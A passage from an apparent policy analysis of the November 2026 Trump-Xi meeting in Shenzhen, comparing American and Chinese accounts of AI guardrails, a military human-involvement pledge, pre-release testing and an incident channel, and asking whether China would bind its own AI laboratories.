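Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. In a New York speech nine days earlier, Bessent said the meeting would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The plan did not include a commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

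The two governments' accounts of the meeting differ on nearly everything specific.

| Subject | American statements, 10 to 20 November | Chinese readout, 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| General aim | Manage shared risks and avoid misunderstandings | Strengthen coordination, guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump said the leaders thought them a good idea | Not mentioned |
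| Humans in military decisions | Bessent said the leaders had agreed on this | Not mentioned |
| Testing before release | Bessent expected an exchange of practices | Not mentioned |
| Incident channel | Bessent said the two sides had agreed to set it up | Not mentioned, though China confirmed it in September |

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from a television interview with Trump. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a second-hand summary, reports that he told NBC both leaders had a strong interest in superintelligence and thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but had not defined them. He also said he would not allow strong regulation. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) also reports that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. It is therefore hard to call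 the guardrails an agreement, since both leaders could want them and still disagree about what they should be.

Bessent described the military pledge in varying terms on CNBC the day after the meeting. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". Many warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an order. The first wording would seem to forbid these guns from working as designed, while the second would probably allow them. Neither wording specifies how much a human has to do, and even a commander who has four seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine is minimally involved.

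China's official readout contains neither pledge. Its one sentence on AI from Xi is about coordination, safety risks and human control. It also reports that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "超级智能" (superintelligence). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) adds that the two sides will draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. That plan might include AI commitments.

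The omissions do not prove that Xi refused, because Chinese readouts are selective and tend to leave out military matters. But China published the sentence about nuclear weapons in 2024, so it can confirm a military pledge when it wants to. The American evidence is also weaker than it was in September, because it consists of interviews. The White House does not appear to have issued a fact sheet on the Shenzhen meeting like the one it issued after the Washington summit. For now, only American sources report that Xi agreed to the military pledge, and Beijing could deny it without contradicting anything it has published.

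It is doubtful whether the dialogue promised for November took place. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date. A week later the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described the exchange as set for that month. There seems to have been no later announcement that officials had held it. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen may have counted as the exchange, since Bessent had linked the two. But that conversation lasted an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, so it could not replace a meeting of specialists to work through a list of reportable incidents.

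### Would China bind its own laboratories?

Abiri calls the incident channel a good first step but notes that it works only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. China has made no known proposal to other governments that would require its own laboratories to test, delay or withhold a model.

The closest thing is the commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, which suggests that China and the United States define major risks together and set consequences for failing to report. If Beijing adopted both ideas, Moonshot and DeepSeek would have to tell officials about serious failures, and the officials would have to tell Washington. This would be a real obligation, but only to report accidents, not to prevent them. But the commentary presents both ideas only as practical directions for the talks. The Chinese negotiator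 it cites said only that time had been short and that the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November.

The contrast between a reckless Trump and a responsible Xi also looks weaker given who proposed each measure. The United States proposed the notification system. Bessent, not a Chinese official, put pre-release testing on the public agenda, and EconoTimes found that China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention such testing. The US Treasury has said more about practical measures than Beijing has, even while Trump was mocking the idea of guardrails.

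A binding rule would be hard to agree on partly because the two countries' AI companies operate differently. If both countries promised to stop developers from publishing the weights of any model that failed an agreed test for biological weapons, the leading American laboratories would lose almost nothing, since they already keep their weights private. Moonshot and DeepSeek would risk losing their main way of reaching foreign users. A limit on the compute used to train a single model would restrict American companies most, because they have the most compute. A fair agreement would probably need to combine both kinds of limit, and nobody has publicly offered one. An incident channel is easier to agree on because it restrains neither side.

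### A willing partner, or an easy position?

Some facts support the view that China is the more willing partner. It has asked for international cooperation on AI since 2023, under three sets of American policies, counting Trump's change of mind in 2026. It also confirmed the incident channel in writing and kept talking when it had an excuse to stop. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. But when the United States announced tighter chip controls in November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Xi still met Trump and called for coordination on AI. A China Daily editorial on 12 November had accused the Americans of contradicting themselves by promoting AI cooperation while restricting technology exports, but it still supported the dialogue.

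However, these facts fit the less flattering view almost as well. Xi gives up nothing by talking about human control while Trump refuses to discuss rules, and doing so makes China look responsible to the governments that heard the laboratories' warnings at the Security Council. Even a bold Chinese proposal would be weak evidence against that view, because Beijing could expect Washington to reject it. China has not made one, and has signed general statements but not the most demanding one. It has also published less about the Shenzhen pledges than the Americans have.

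The present record favours the second view, but Washington has never offered Beijing a limit that would bind both countries' laboratories, so no one knows whether Xi would accept one. Joint leadership would depend on conditional offers, and neither side has made one. Sheehan expects few such offers. He thinks the most important measures will be domestic for now, and that the two countries can still help each other by sharing ways to test models for dangers that cross borders.

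China could show more willingness without waiting for an American offer. It could publish the military pledge in its own words, name the office that will answer the incident channel, or report a failure in a Chinese model before foreign testers find it. China would give up almost nothing by taking the first two steps, and an obvious occasion for them is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The third would be much better evidence of willingness, because it would embarrass a Chinese company and perhaps lose it customers.
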